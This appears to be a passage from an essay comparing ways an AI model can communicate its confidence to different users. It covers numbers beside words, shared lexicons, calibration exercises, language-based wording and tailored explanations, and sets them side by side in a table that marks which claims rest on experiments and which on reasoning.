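Another design gives everyone the same statement, such as "there's about a 70% chance that the museum is open", and varies only the explanation around it. Srinivasan and Thomason's trust experiments suggest that varying the explanation can improve decisions.

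People also seem to want an explanation of the number. Several interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* wanted to know how the chatbot calculated its confidence, and many asked for sources. In the experiment, participants who saw source icons with worded confidence were slightly more satisfied than any other group with the information they had for judging the answer.

An explanation can make an answer sound more or less sure, so a developer could hide the number and ask readers how sure the rest of the answer sounds. If Ana's and Ben's versions get different ratings, the assistant is still tailoring its confidence wording.

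### The five designs compared

In the table, (E) marks entries based on experiments with people, and (R) marks entries based on reasoning, including the illustrative calculations in earlier sections.

| Design | Misunderstanding removed | Personal data needed | Ease of audit | Sameness across users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number beside the word | A substantial part, though many readings still miss the stated range (E) | None (R) | Easy, because answers with the same number can be pooled (R) | Same word and number (R) |
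| Shared lexicon | Little when people only have a table (E); unknown for learning together (R) | None for a table; a record of readings for learning together (R) | Easy if everyone has the same lexicon (R) | Same words, but users may learn them unequally (R) |
| Short calibration exercise | About a quarter of the squared error after one reading (R) | One or two numbers, which the user can see and delete (R) | Hard without those numbers (R) | Different words for the same credence (R) |
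| Language only | Only differences between languages, so none for Ana and Ben (R) | None beyond the message (R) | One check per language (R) | Same within a language (R) |
| Fixed statement, tailored explanation | Depends on the statement (R); adapted explanations can reduce reliance errors (E) | Whatever the explanation adapts to (R) | Easy for the statement, harder for the explanation (R) | Same statement, different explanations (R) |

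Most of these designs work well together. An assistant could choose its word according to the language, put a number beside it and adapt the explanation to what the user asks. But a number doesn't combine well with a word fitted to one user. Ana would find "very likely (about 70%)" natural, but if Ben read her copy, he would see a phrase he takes to mean 90% beside a figure of 70%. Ana wouldn't need the fitted phrase either, because she can see from the number how sure the assistant is. Fitting words to individuals is therefore mainly useful for people who would rather not see numbers.
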